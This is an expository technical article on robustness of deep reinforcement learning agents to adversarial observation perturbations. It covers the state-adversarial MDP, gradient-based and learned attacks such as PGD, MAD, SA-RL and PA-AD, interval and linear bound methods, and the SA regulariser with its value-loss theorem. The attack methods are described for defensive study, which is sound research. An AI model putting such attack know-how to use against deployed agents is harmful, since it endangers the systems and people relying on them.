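# Penalising sensitivity to observation perturbations in deep reinforcement learning

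## Perturbed observations and what makes a policy robust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards which actions to take in its environment. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions or scores them. The agent works from observations such as camera images, joint angles or a satellite position fix, and these contain errors. Some errors are ordinary sensor noise, and an attacker may add others. A small change in a neural network's input can sharply change its output, so an agent that performs well on exact observations can fail when they are slightly wrong.

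One family of defences adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form as $L_{\text{DRL}} + \lambda L_{\text{robust}}$, where $L_{\text{DRL}}$ is the learning algorithm's ordinary loss and $L_{\text{robust}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the agent's sensitivity to small changes in its observations. The main alternative is attack-driven training, in which the agent trains on episodes that an adversary perturbs. This usually needs extra episodes to train the adversary, and its simplest versions have often failed.

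*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car that finds its position by GPS and plans a route to a goal past a wall. If the GPS reading is slightly off, a route that would be safe from the reported position can take the car into the wall.

### States, actions, returns and values

A Markov decision process is the standard description of such a task. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, which for the car consists of its position, heading and speed. The agent takes an action $a$, such as setting a steering angle. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s, a, s')$, perhaps a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for a collision. "Markov" means that the next state depends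 only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Theoretical work usually uses a discounted return, which multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value, and an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 100. Experimental papers mostly report the undiscounted total per episode, averaged over several episodes. The clean return is this total when the observations are not perturbed.

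The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage of the action, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is positive if the action is better than what the policy does on average. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.

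The experiments on robustness mostly use three learning algorithms. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes value-based methods, which fit a network to $Q$, from policy-based methods, which optimise the policy directly.

The deep Q-network (DQN) is a value-based method. Its network takes in a state and estimates $Q$ for each available action. Training draws past steps from a memory and moves the estimate for the action taken towards a target, which is the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate at the next state. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, which suits a small set of actions such as left, straight on and right.

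Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-based method that trains a network to output a probability distribution over actions. For a steering angle, this is usually a bell curve whose centre the network computes from the state. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates the advantage of each action using a second network that predicts $V$. It then makes better-than-average actions more probable and the others less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one update.

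Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a policy network, which outputs a single action rather than a probability distribution over actions, and a critic network, which estimates $Q(s,a)$. Training adjusts the policy network to raise the critic's estimate for the action the policy outputs.

A wrong observation harms a DQN agent only if it changes which action ranks first. In PPO it shifts the whole distribution over actions, and in DDPG it directly changes the single action the policy outputs.

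### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which is now the usual framework. It extends the ordinary Markov decision process with a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing the observations that an adversary may substitute for the true one. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, while the environment transitions from the true state $s$.

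In most experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation that differs from $s$ by at most the budget $\epsilon$ in each coordinate. Suppose the car is 2.0 metres from the wall and the budget is half a metre. The adversary may report any point in a square one metre wide, centred on the true position. If it reports 2.5 metres, the policy steers as it would at 2.5 metres, but the car moves from its true position, 2.0 metres from the wall. The adversary can use the full budget at every step. For Atari video games, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a common budget is 1/255, which is one brightness level of an ordinary digital image. For the simulated walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, typical budgets are 0.05 to 0.15 on rescaled state coordinates.

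The adversary can change only what the agent observes. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, conclude that any loss must come from the agent choosing a poor action, since the rewards and transition dynamics do not change. They also stress that the adversary knows the true state and, in the strongest attacks, the agent's network, while the agent has only the altered observation.

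Wu and colleagues list five possible targets for an attack on a reinforcement learning system: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Several related problems are called robust reinforcement learning, and a defence against one may not help with another. In a robust Markov decision process, the dynamics are uncertain. For example, a car's position readings are exact, but the road may be icier than in training. With perturbed actions, the wheels turn by a different angle from the one the policy chose. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker falsifies the rewards or data from which the agent learns. An observation attack changes only the input to the trained policy, leaving the road, the steering and the policy itself unchanged.

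Ordinary models of imperfect sensing do not cover this case either. A partially observable Markov decision process assigns each state fixed probabilities of producing each observation, whereas the adversary in an SA-MDP chooses the observation that most harms the policy it faces. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two models coincide only when the adversary is fixed.

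Image classifiers also fail on slightly altered inputs, but their mistakes don't affect the inputs that follow. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises this difference from reinforcement learning, where the harm compounds along the trajectory. One bad turn takes the car somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and the next slightly wrong reading there may do more damage than the first.

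### The value of a policy under its strongest adversary

For a fixed policy $\pi$, write $\tilde V(s)$ for the expected discounted return from $s$ when the adversary plays as harmfully as $B$ allows. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that it satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\bigr].$$

The false observation $\hat s$ appears only inside the policy, while the transition and the reward depend on the true state $s$. If we remove the minimum and set $\hat s = s$, we get the ordinary Bellman equation.

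The equation has exactly one solution because applying its right-hand side brings any two guesses, $V_1$ and $V_2$, closer together. At a given state, let $\hat s$ be the observation that attains the minimum for $V_2$. The minimum for $V_1$ is at most the value that $V_1$ gives with the same $\hat s$. Both expressions then have the same action probabilities and rewards, so the rewards cancel and the minimum for $V_1$ exceeds the minimum for $V_2$ by at most $\gamma$ times an average of $V_1 - V_2$. Swapping the guesses gives the same limit in the other direction, so each pass through the equation shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its former size. Two distinct solutions would contradict this, since a pass would leave both unchanged. Because the gap shrinks with every pass, applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any starting guess also approaches the solution.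 At $\gamma = 0.99$, 500 passes reduce the initial error to less than one per cent of its size.

When the numbers of states and actions are finite, a fixed policy in this setting always has a strongest adversary. For the adversary, the policy and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the state is the true state, the action is the observation to report, and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. By standard theory, this process has an optimal solution that is deterministic, so the adversary needs no randomness. The equation evaluates a given policy but does not find the best one, and an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state.

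In 2021, Zhang and colleagues solved a small case exactly, without a neural network. An agent on a grid earns +1 for reaching a target and −1 each time it enters a trap, and the adversary may report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one. The policy that is optimal without an adversary walks straight to the target. Under the strongest adversary, the same policy walks into a trap repeatedly, and its total reward falls without limit. A policy can therefore be sensitive to observation perturbations even without a neural network, because the right action in one cell can be disastrous in a neighbouring one.

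The worst-case return is the return under the strongest allowed adversary, and a policy is robust at a given budget to the extent that this return stays high. It can stay high because the action hardly changes anywhere in $B(s)$, or because the changes barely reduce the return, as when the car swerves in an empty car park. A small gap between clean and worst-case return does not by itself make a policy robust, since a car that always steers straight ahead has no gap but never reaches its goal.

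### Attacks and what they can establish

Solving the equation exactly requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states. Deep reinforcement learning has neither, so experimenters estimate the worst case by attacking the trained agent. The first demonstrations date from 2017. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents trained by DQN and two other algorithms in four Atari games. They changed every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that, to a first approximation, most reduced the network's preference for its highest-ranked action. In many cases a change of 0.001 per pixel, too small to be preserved in an 8-bit image, cut the return by at least half. Perturbations computed on one network often worked on another trained for the same game. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*,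 independently found similar failures in Pong.

Later evaluations use a fairly standard set of attacks. Random noise samples from the perturbation set without optimising anything. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small gradient steps, keeping the result inside the set. Against DQN, PGD is used to make any action other than the original top choice rank first. A critic-based attack searches for the observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest $Q$ in the true state, as estimated by the critic learned during training. This attack fails if the critic is poor, and PPO does not train a $Q$ critic.

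Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks in 2020 to avoid this dependence. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack picks the false observation at which the policy's action distribution differs most from its distribution at the true observation, as measured by KL divergence, regardless of whether the new action is harmful. Robust Sarsa (RS) learns a new $Q$ function from the trained policy's behaviour, with a penalty that keeps the function smooth, and then uses it in the critic-based attack.

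None of these attacks plans a sequence of perturbations. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks myopic because they spoil only the present action, whereas a stronger adversary might leave a harmless turn alone to lead the car into a dead end later. Learned attacks do plan ahead. SA-RL, from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary network to minimise the agent's total reward, and it needs no access to the agent's internals. PA-AD, by Sun and colleagues, divides the attack between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the policy's actions, and the actor searches the perturbation set for the observation that pushes them furthest that way. A direction has far fewer dimensions than a whole image, which makes the director's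 choice easier to learn, but the actor needs access to the agent's network.

Sun and colleagues ran several of these attacks on ordinary PPO agents in four MuJoCo tasks. The figures are average returns over 50 episodes.

| Task and budget | Clean | Random noise | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker, 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
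| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |

An attacked return is the total reward per episode under a named attack. Apart from sampling error, it is an upper bound on the worst-case return, because the worst case is the minimum over all allowed adversaries and the attack is one of them. On Ant, the agent loses less than a tenth of its return under random noise, but PA-AD, with the same budget, lowers the return to −2580. The table does not rule out an even lower return under another attack.

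SA-RL and PA-AD would both find the strongest adversary if their training reached its optimum, but it isn't guaranteed to. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD. But on Pong, where a DQN agent had a return of 21 without an attack, SA-RL barely learned and reduced the return only to 20, while PA-AD reduced it to −21, the lowest possible score.

Careful evaluations therefore run many attacks and report the lowest return found. For each agent in their 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 value functions for RS and between 100 and 200 SA-RL adversaries with different settings. Their lowest return for an Ant agent trained with a robustness penalty was 2511. Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to attack a penalty-trained agent on the same task with the same budget, and its return fell to −1296.

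## Finding or bounding the worst nearby observation

A penalty on sensitivity has to measure the largest change that an adversary could cause. Let $\mu(s)$ be the output of a policy network, such as the centre of PPO's action distribution. A simple penalty at state $s$ is

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} g(\hat s), \qquad g(\hat s) = \lVert \mu(\hat s) - \mu(s) \rVert^2 .$$

Training therefore contains an inner problem, finding the nearby observation that changes the output most, and an outer problem, adjusting the weights to make that change small. The inner problem is hard. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) that computing the exact output range of a neural network is NP-complete. The PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues trained on Hopper and Walker in 2020 went through 976 batches of 2048 steps, with ten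 passes over each batch, which makes about 20 million inner problems.

Exact solvers are far too slow to find the worst nearby observation during training. In one benchmark of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the fastest tool needed 13 seconds to prove a property of one network and 481 seconds for another, and many cases stayed unsolved. Training methods estimate the maximum instead. A search for a bad observation gives a value at or below the true maximum, so even if training pushes that value down to 0.01, the search may have missed a worse observation. A guaranteed upper bound is at or above the true maximum, so if training pushes the bound down to 0.01, the true maximum is at most 0.01.

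### Searching by gradient ascent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), described earlier as an attack, can also search for the worst nearby observation during training. Each step changes the observation to increase the objective. A common version takes $K$ steps and shifts every coordinate by $\epsilon/K$ each time, so it cannot leave the allowed set.

For a DQN agent, the objective is the amount by which another action's $Q$-value exceeds that of the originally preferred action. This usually has a non-zero gradient at the true observation, so the search can start there. With the squared difference $g$ it can't. The gradient of $g$ is

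$$\nabla g(\hat s) = 2\,J(\hat s)^\top \bigl(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\bigr),$$

where $J(\hat s)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. At $\hat s = s$ the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero however sensitive the policy is. Take a policy $\mu(s) = 3s$ at $s = 2$ with a budget of 0.1. Then $g(\hat s) = 9(\hat s - 2)^2$, which reaches 0.09 at the edge of the set. Gradient ascent from $\hat s = 2$ never moves and returns 0, and training would receive no signal to reduce the sensitivity.

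Zhang and colleagues solved this in 2020 with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step:

$$\hat s_{k+1} = \text{proj}_{B(s)}\Bigl(\hat s_k + \eta \nabla g(\hat s_k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi_k\Bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. The first step is entirely noise and moves the search off the true observation. In the example, the gradient at $\hat s = 2.01$ is already 0.18 and points away from 2. The noise can also move later steps out of a shallow local maximum. Starting PGD from a random point in $B(s)$ would also avoid the zero gradient.

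Neither method is sure to find the global maximum, because the output of a neural network can have many local peaks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a network classifies a handwritten eight. PGD ran for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points and found no perturbed image that the network misclassified. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation budget found one that the network classified as a two.

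Each search step needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps for PPO and five for DDPG. Training time grew less than tenfold because the simulator took most of the time in many of their tasks and the policy networks were small (two hidden layers of 64 units for PPO).

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. For a linear layer $z = Wx + b$, it is convenient to describe the inputs by the centres $c$ and radii $r$ of their intervals. The outputs then have

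$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. An output is largest when each input with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and each input with a negative weight at its lower limit, so every input adds its radius times the size of its weight. A ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$ that many networks apply after a linear layer, never decreases, so it turns the interval $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$.

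Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden units that both equal $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and an output equal to the first unit minus the second. The output is 0 for every input. Let the true input be 1 and the perturbation budget 0.1.

1. The input lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$, with centre 1 and radius 0.1.
2. Both hidden units have weight 1, so each has the interval $[0.9, 1.1]$ before the ReLU. The ReLU leaves it unchanged because both limits are positive.
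3. The output weights are 1 and −1. The centre is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the radius is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$.

IBP returns $[-0.2, 0.2]$. The output could reach 0.2 only if the first unit were 1.1 and the second 0.9, which would require the input to have both values at once. IBP includes this impossible case because, after the first layer, it keeps an interval for each unit but no record that both depend on the same input. The resulting bound on the squared change is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so a penalty based on it would penalise a policy whose output does not change at all. SGLD would return the correct value, 0.

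The same loss of information matters when two $Q$-values rise and fall together. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and two actions have the values $10h$ and $10h - 1$. Bounding each value separately gives the intervals $[9, 11]$ and $[8, 10]$, which overlap even though the first action is always better by 1. Subtracting the formulas before bounding them gives the correct gap. Gowal and colleagues do this for the last linear layer of their classifiers and report a small but consistent improvement.

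### How the bounds loosen with depth and tighten in training

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses how loose interval bound propagation (IBP) is in networks without ReLUs. For two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, the true output radius is $|W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon$, while IBP gives $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon$. Positive and negative contributions can cancel in the true radius because they are summed before the absolute value is taken. In the worked example, the contributions are 1 and −1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the true radius is 0 and the IBP radius is 0.2.

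The errors multiply with depth. For example, if each layer replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, two layers turn $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, so the true radius doubles every two layers. IBP's radius doubles at every layer, because IBP adds the two input radii for both the sum and the difference. After ten layers the true radius is $32\epsilon$ and IBP's is $1024\epsilon$. For networks with random initial weights, Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio of the true radius to IBP's falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width.

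Training against the bound tightens it, because the optimiser can lower the penalty by removing cancellations as well as by making the network less sensitive. In the worked example, the IBP radius is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute output weights, so gradient descent on the bound shrinks both weights towards 0. The output stays at 0 throughout, while the false interval shrinks towards zero width.

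Gowal and colleagues measured how tight the bounds become in digit classifiers trained this way, with a budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. IBP could not rule out an error on 8.21 per cent of the test images, and a much slower method built around an exact solver reduced that only to 8.05 per cent. The gap was wider on small colour photographs with a budget of 2/255, at 55.88 per cent for IBP and 49.98 per cent for the slower method.

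Removing cancellations restricts what the network can compute. For IBP to be exact in a two-layer linear network, all paths from a given input to a given output must contribute with the same sign. Mao and colleagues' result implies that with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 signs in the overall input-output matrix can be chosen freely. They also found that training without IBP barely tightened the bounds and gave higher accuracy but less robustness. The loss of accuracy from IBP training can be large. On a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs, Gowal and colleagues' IBP-trained network misclassified 84 per cent of unaltered images, against 49 per cent for ordinary training.

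The initial looseness also makes training unstable. Training on IBP bounds alone often diverges, so practitioners usually start with a perturbation budget of zero and raise it gradually.

### Linear relaxations

A convex relaxation replaces the exact relation between a unit's input and output with a larger convex set that is easier to optimise over. CROWN, the main example here, uses straight lines. If a ReLU's input interval $[l, u]$ is entirely positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is entirely negative, the output is 0. Only when the interval contains 0 does CROWN need an approximation, for which it uses

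$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

CROWN then works backwards from the output, substituting the lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the original input. The extremes of this function over the perturbation set are easy to compute. Contributions from the same input cancel during the substitution. In the worked example, both ReLUs are always active, so the output becomes $x - x$ and the bound is exactly 0.

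At an input of 0 with the same budget, the input to both ReLUs lies in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, so CROWN has to approximate them. It sets the slope $\alpha$ to 0 or 1, and either choice gives the same output interval as IBP, $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ would halve that interval. Newer verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), optimise these slopes and split ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative into separate cases, which takes more computation.

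Full CROWN runs a backward calculation for every hidden unit to find its $l$ and $u$. CROWN-IBP (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gets $l$ and $u$ from a quick IBP pass and runs the backward calculation only for the final outputs. On the colour photographs at 2/255, CROWN-IBP training left 46.03 per cent of test images without a guarantee, compared with 55.88 per cent for IBP training.

Tighter bounds do not always make a better training objective. Mao and colleagues report that training with IBP, the least precise method, has consistently outperformed training with tighter bounds, and they cite the explanation that precise bounds create harder optimisation problems. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that relaxations do best at small perturbation budgets but appear to restrict the weights too much at large ones. For most settings, Zhang and colleagues therefore began with the CROWN-IBP bound,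 which steadies early training, and moved gradually to plain IBP.

### Cost and network size

The approximate costs per observation are as follows.

| Method | Estimate of the maximum | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD or SGLD, $K$ steps | At or below the true value | $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes |
| IBP | At or above | Two forward passes |
| CROWN-IBP | At or above | IBP, plus about one forward pass per output |
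| Full CROWN | At or above | A forward pass times roughly depth × width |

On a small digit classifier, Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the training data at 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for training with seven PGD steps, and two minutes for an earlier convex relaxation.

Policy networks suit CROWN-IBP because they have few outputs, usually one for each action or joint. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents auto_LiRPA, a library that makes CROWN-IBP easy to apply. It is designed to derive linear bounds automatically for any network written in PyTorch. The bounds are differentiable, so a network can be trained on them as on an ordinary loss. For classifiers with many outputs, the paper's "loss fusion" technique bounds the loss itself, a single number, instead of every output.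 Zhang and colleagues used the library in 2020 for all their bound-based agents and estimated that computing the bounds takes a few times as much computation as a forward pass. WocaR, the method in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), uses the library to find which actions an adversary could induce.

For small control networks, the simulator often takes up most of the running time, so the choice between search and bounds can depend on whether a guarantee is worth the extra restriction on the policy. With larger image networks, the computation per pass matters more. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) chose plain IBP for their method, RADIAL, to save computation, and used it to train a convolutional network considerably larger than their Atari networks. Search also takes more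 computation on larger networks, but its estimate doesn't automatically loosen with depth. In Mao and colleagues' image experiments, wider networks improved the best guaranteed accuracy and deeper ones did not, which suggests adding width when enlarging a network that must still be bounded.

The strongest certified training methods for classifiers now combine search and bounds. One of them, SABR, searches for a bad input and then applies IBP to a small box around it instead of to the whole perturbation set. The smaller box gives tighter bounds and restricts the network less, but the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so any guarantee has to come from a separate check of the trained network.

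## The state-adversarial penalty on changes in the policy

Penalising changes in a policy's output makes sense only if a policy whose output changes little also loses little return. Zhang and colleagues argued for this link in 2020 and used it to derive the state-adversarial (SA) regulariser, which penalises the largest change in the policy's action distribution within the perturbation set. They acknowledge that it resembles smoothness penalties already used for classifiers. Its justification in reinforcement learning is a theorem that bounds how much value an adversary can take away.

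### Why small changes in action limit the loss of value

The theorem measures changes in the policy by total variation distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over actions, this is

$$D_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. If a policy steers left with probability 0.7 at the car's true position and 0.6 at the reported one, and otherwise steers right, the distance is 0.1.

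Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward for a single step. The theorem states that in every state

$$V^\pi(s) - \tilde V(s) \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_{s'} \max_{\hat s \in B(s')} D_{\text{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s'), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\bigr), \qquad \alpha = 2\Bigl[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr] R_{\max}.$$

The left-hand side is the value lost to the strongest adversary, and $s'$ ranges over all states. The argument has three premises.

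1. An attacked policy behaves like an ordinary policy. If the adversary reports $\nu(s)$ whenever the true state is $s$, the agent acts exactly like one that sees the true state and follows $\pi'(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \nu(s))$. The loss from the attack is therefore the difference in value between two policies in the same, unperturbed environment.
2. The two policies are close in every state. The adversary must choose $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$, so the distance between $\pi$ and $\pi'$ at any state is at most $\delta$, the double maximum in the theorem.
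3. Policies that are close in every state have similar values. Zhang and colleagues took this premise from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, who limit the difference in return between any two policies in terms of the total variation distance between them.

A short argument shows why the third premise holds. Run a clean agent and an attacked agent side by side from the same state, using the same random numbers. Two draws from distributions at distance $\delta$ can be paired so that they differ with probability at most $\delta$. While the agents share a state, they therefore choose different actions with probability at most $\delta$, and if they choose the same action they move to the same next state. By step $k$, counting from 0, they have had $k+1$ chances to part, so the probability that they have parted is at most $(k+1)\delta$. From then on their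 rewards differ by at most $2R_{\max}$ per step. The expected loss is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k (k+1)\,\delta \cdot 2R_{\max} = \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta.$$

This constant is slightly larger than the one in the theorem. Andam and colleagues call the 2020 constant incorrect and replace it with the one just derived. Achiam and colleagues' bound adds the reward lost directly by taking different actions to the reward lost by reaching different states. Zhang and colleagues omitted a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the direct loss.

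The original constant is too small. In one counterexample, a car earns 1 per step while it stays on the road and −1 per step forever after it leaves. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an adversary that can make it leave with probability 0.00001 per step lowers its value by 0.1998, but the 2020 theorem bounds the loss at 0.1980. The correction has little practical effect. It raises the constant by at most a third, at $\gamma = 0.5$, and by only 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025), for example, still uses the original constant.

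Andam and colleagues also replace the maximum over states with an average over the states that the clean policy visits, in which a state $k$ steps ahead has weight proportional to $\gamma^k$. This is enough because, in the side-by-side argument, the chance that the agents diverge at a given step depends only on the clean agent's state, and the bound already assumes the largest possible loss after that. States that the agent reaches only after a successful attack therefore don't affect the bound.

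Both versions limit only how much value a policy loses under attack, and a policy can avoid that loss by ignoring its observations. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the adversary may report any state. The best policy without an adversary has a value of 100 in every state, but its value falls to 0 under attack. A policy that chooses between the actions at random behaves the same whatever it observes, so the distance is 0 and its value stays at 50 under attack.

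### What the bound says in numbers

With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, every value lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can cost more than 200. The 2020 constant is

$$\alpha = 2\Bigl[1 + \frac{0.99}{0.01^2}\Bigr] = 19{,}802.$$

At a distance of about 0.01, the theorem permits a loss of 200, which is no restriction. These numbers are realistic, since Zhang and colleagues' Atari agents had a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards clipped to this range.

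Part of the trouble is the estimate $(k+1)\delta$ for the probability that the agents have parted. At $\delta = 0.01$ it reaches 2 after 200 steps, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, identify the same flaw in a standard result on value errors caused by an inaccurate model of the environment. They track the probability that has not yet gone astray, which shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and obtain a bound that levels off instead of growing without limit. They study altered environments, but the same step works for altered observations. The probability that the two agents are still together after step $k$ is at least $(1-\delta)^{k+1}$, which gives

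$$V^\pi(s) - \tilde V(s) \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

The following losses are for $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of size at most 1.

| Largest distance $\delta$ | Corrected linear bound | Bound that levels off | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 18 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 101 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 183 | 200 |

The car that can never return to the road loses exactly the amount in the third column, so the bound cannot be tightened without assumptions about the task. At a distance of 0.1, an adversary can cause a loss of more than 90 per cent of the range in some environments. In most tasks the loss is smaller. A walking robot, for example, can often recover from one poor movement, but a bound based only on the discount factor and the size of the rewards does not account for this.

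### From the theorem to a training loss

Training doesn't minimise the right-hand side of the theorem. Zhang and colleagues make several replacements to obtain a loss they can compute.

The penalty sums over the states in the training batch instead of taking the maximum over all states. Checking every state is impossible in a continuous state space, and a maximum would also let a single state determine the whole gradient. Andam and colleagues' averaged bound supports this choice, but it needs states visited by the policy being trained, whereas the batch comes from the policy before the update. They show that the bound still holds if it includes an extra term proportional to the distance between the old and new policies. PPO does not minimise this term explicitly, but its clipping rule discourages large updates.

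The next replacement is KL divergence for total variation distance. The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average of $\log(P(a)/Q(a))$ when $a$ is drawn from $P$. Pinsker's inequality relates the two:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

KL divergence has a simple formula for PPO's bell curves. Achiam and colleagues point out that the inequality also holds for averages, so an average KL divergence of 0.02 over visited states guarantees an average distance of at most 0.1. The penalty uses the KL divergence without the square root. For bell curves of fixed width, doubling the shift of the centre quadruples the KL divergence, so one large change adds more to the penalty than several small ones of the same total size.

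A tuned penalty weight $\kappa$ then replaces $\alpha$, because a weight near 20,000 would leave the ordinary loss with almost no influence. The theorem can't be used to choose $\kappa$. Zhang and colleagues searched values from 0.003 to 1 for PPO, 0.1 to 1,000 for DDPG and 0.005 to 0.02 for DQN. Achiam and colleagues had the same problem with their own bound, whose penalty on policy changes is so large at discount factors near 1 that the policy can only take small steps.

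Finally, a search or an upper bound replaces the exact maximum over $B(s)$, as in the previous section. Minimising the resulting loss still discourages large changes in the policy, in line with the theorem, but a low loss doesn't imply a useful limit on how much an attack can reduce the value.

The penalty also treats all states alike, so a given change in steering is penalised as much in an empty car park as beside a wall. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, class it among the methods that act on each state separately and ignore how perturbations accumulate along a trajectory. The theorem accounts for this accumulation only through its constant, which is absorbed into the penalty weight.

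### The penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of PPO's Gaussian policy usually does not depend on the state. The KL divergence between the policy at $s$ and at $\hat s$ then depends only on how far the mean $\mu$ moves, and the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \bigl(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\bigr)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \bigl(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\bigr).$$

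This is the squared difference of means from the previous section, with each action coordinate weighted by the inverse of its variance. For example, a single steering action might have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean that an adversary can shift by 0.1.

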